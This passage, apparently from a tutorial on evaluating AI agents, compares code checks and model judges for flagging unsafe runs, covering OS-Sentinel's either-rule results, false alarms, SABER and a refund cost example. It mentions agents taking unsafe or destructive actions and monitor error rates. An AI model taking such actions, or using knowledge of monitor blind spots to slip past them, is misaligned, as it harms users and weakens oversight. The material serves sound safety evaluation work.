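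Each rule also has to handle missing verdicts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts a run as unsafe if it finds any violation. If it finds none but some judgments remain unresolved, it excludes the run from the rate of unsafe runs and separately tracks how many runs it could assess.

### Combining code with a judge of screenshots

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the either rule to agents on phones. By default, it flags a run if either code or a model judge finds a problem. After each step, the code compares a fingerprint of the system files' sizes, owners and modification times with the previous one. It also searches the text on the screen for sensitive terms and for patterns such as card numbers. The judge reads the screenshots and the agent's actions.

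The researchers tested it on 204 runs, half of them unsafe. The paper reports accuracy and F1 for judges that read each run in blocks of consecutive steps, and approximate error rates can be calculated from these figures.

| Judge model | Unsafe runs caught by the judge | With the code added | Safe runs flagged by the judge | With the code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% | 28% | 55% |
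| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 77% | 33% | 33% |

With GPT-4o, the system caught about 27 more unsafe runs and raised about 27 more false alarms, so accuracy stayed at 60.8%. F1 rose from 56.0 to 66.1 because it does not count safe runs correctly left unflagged. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system caught more unsafe runs with almost no extra false alarms. The code is the same in both cases, so its false alarms would have to fall almost entirely on safe runs that Claude had already flagged. The paper does not explain this difference, and developers may not get the Claude result with another model.

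Sun and colleagues also tried counting a run as unsafe only when both the code and the judge flagged it. F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.2 to 52.8. The published figures imply that this rule caught about 37% of unsafe runs and flagged about 5% of safe ones. The drop in accuracy is less certain, because the 73.2% accuracy that the paper reports here for counting a run as unsafe when either flagged it does not match its main results. The low recall would still be expected if the code and the judge mostly catch different problems. Setia and colleagues point out that the comparison cannot show why they catch different problems, because one is code and the other a model, and they also read different evidence.

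A common false alarm occurs when the user asks the agent to clear an app's cache. The code detects that files have changed and reports a destructive operation, although the user requested it.

Sun and colleagues defend the either rule by arguing that a false alarm only pauses the agent until someone confirms the action, while a missed harm may be irreversible. This is reasonable when pauses are rare. With GPT-4o, however, the system would interrupt more than half of all safe runs, and users who see that many warnings may start to approve actions without reading the warnings. The rule is easier to defend for a one-off safety test, where a false alarm only takes up a researcher's time.

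*SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents, also judges runs from the agents' actions and the resulting files. According to Setia and colleagues, it too flags a run if either its rules or its model judge finds harm. They argue that three groups choosing this method independently counts in its favor. But all three were looking for harm, where a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, so their choice is not evidence that the method suits ordinary task scoring.

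### A decision on order 1042

In state B, the transcript judge passes the run and the state judge fails it. The shop shouldn't weigh the two verdicts equally, because the transcript cannot show whether the conditions about the refund and order 1043 were met. The state judge should decide those, and the transcript judge should decide whether the customer gave an explicit yes, if the shop requires one. Ye and colleagues similarly use code for exact rules and a model for the rest.

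The state judge may still have misread the refund record. Suppose the shop has labelled past runs in which the transcript judge accepted the refund and the state judge rejected it, and the refund was really wrong in 70% of them. Leaving a wrong refund uncorrected costs the shop €60 in complaints and staff time. Sending €80 to the card when the customer has already received it costs €80. An employee can check the payment record for €5. The expected costs are

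$$\text{accept the run: } 0.7 \times 60 = €42, \qquad \text{send the refund again: } 0.3 \times 80 = €24, \qquad \text{check: } €5.$$

The shop should have the employee check. With these costs, that remains the best choice as long as between about 8% and 94% of such disagreements are real failures.

Training might produce thousands of these disagreements a day, too many for anyone to check. The developer could then give each of these runs a reward of 0 or leave it out of training. If the state judge was wrong about a run, training loses one good example, but in most of these cases a reward of 1 would reinforce a run that sent the customer's money to the wrong place.
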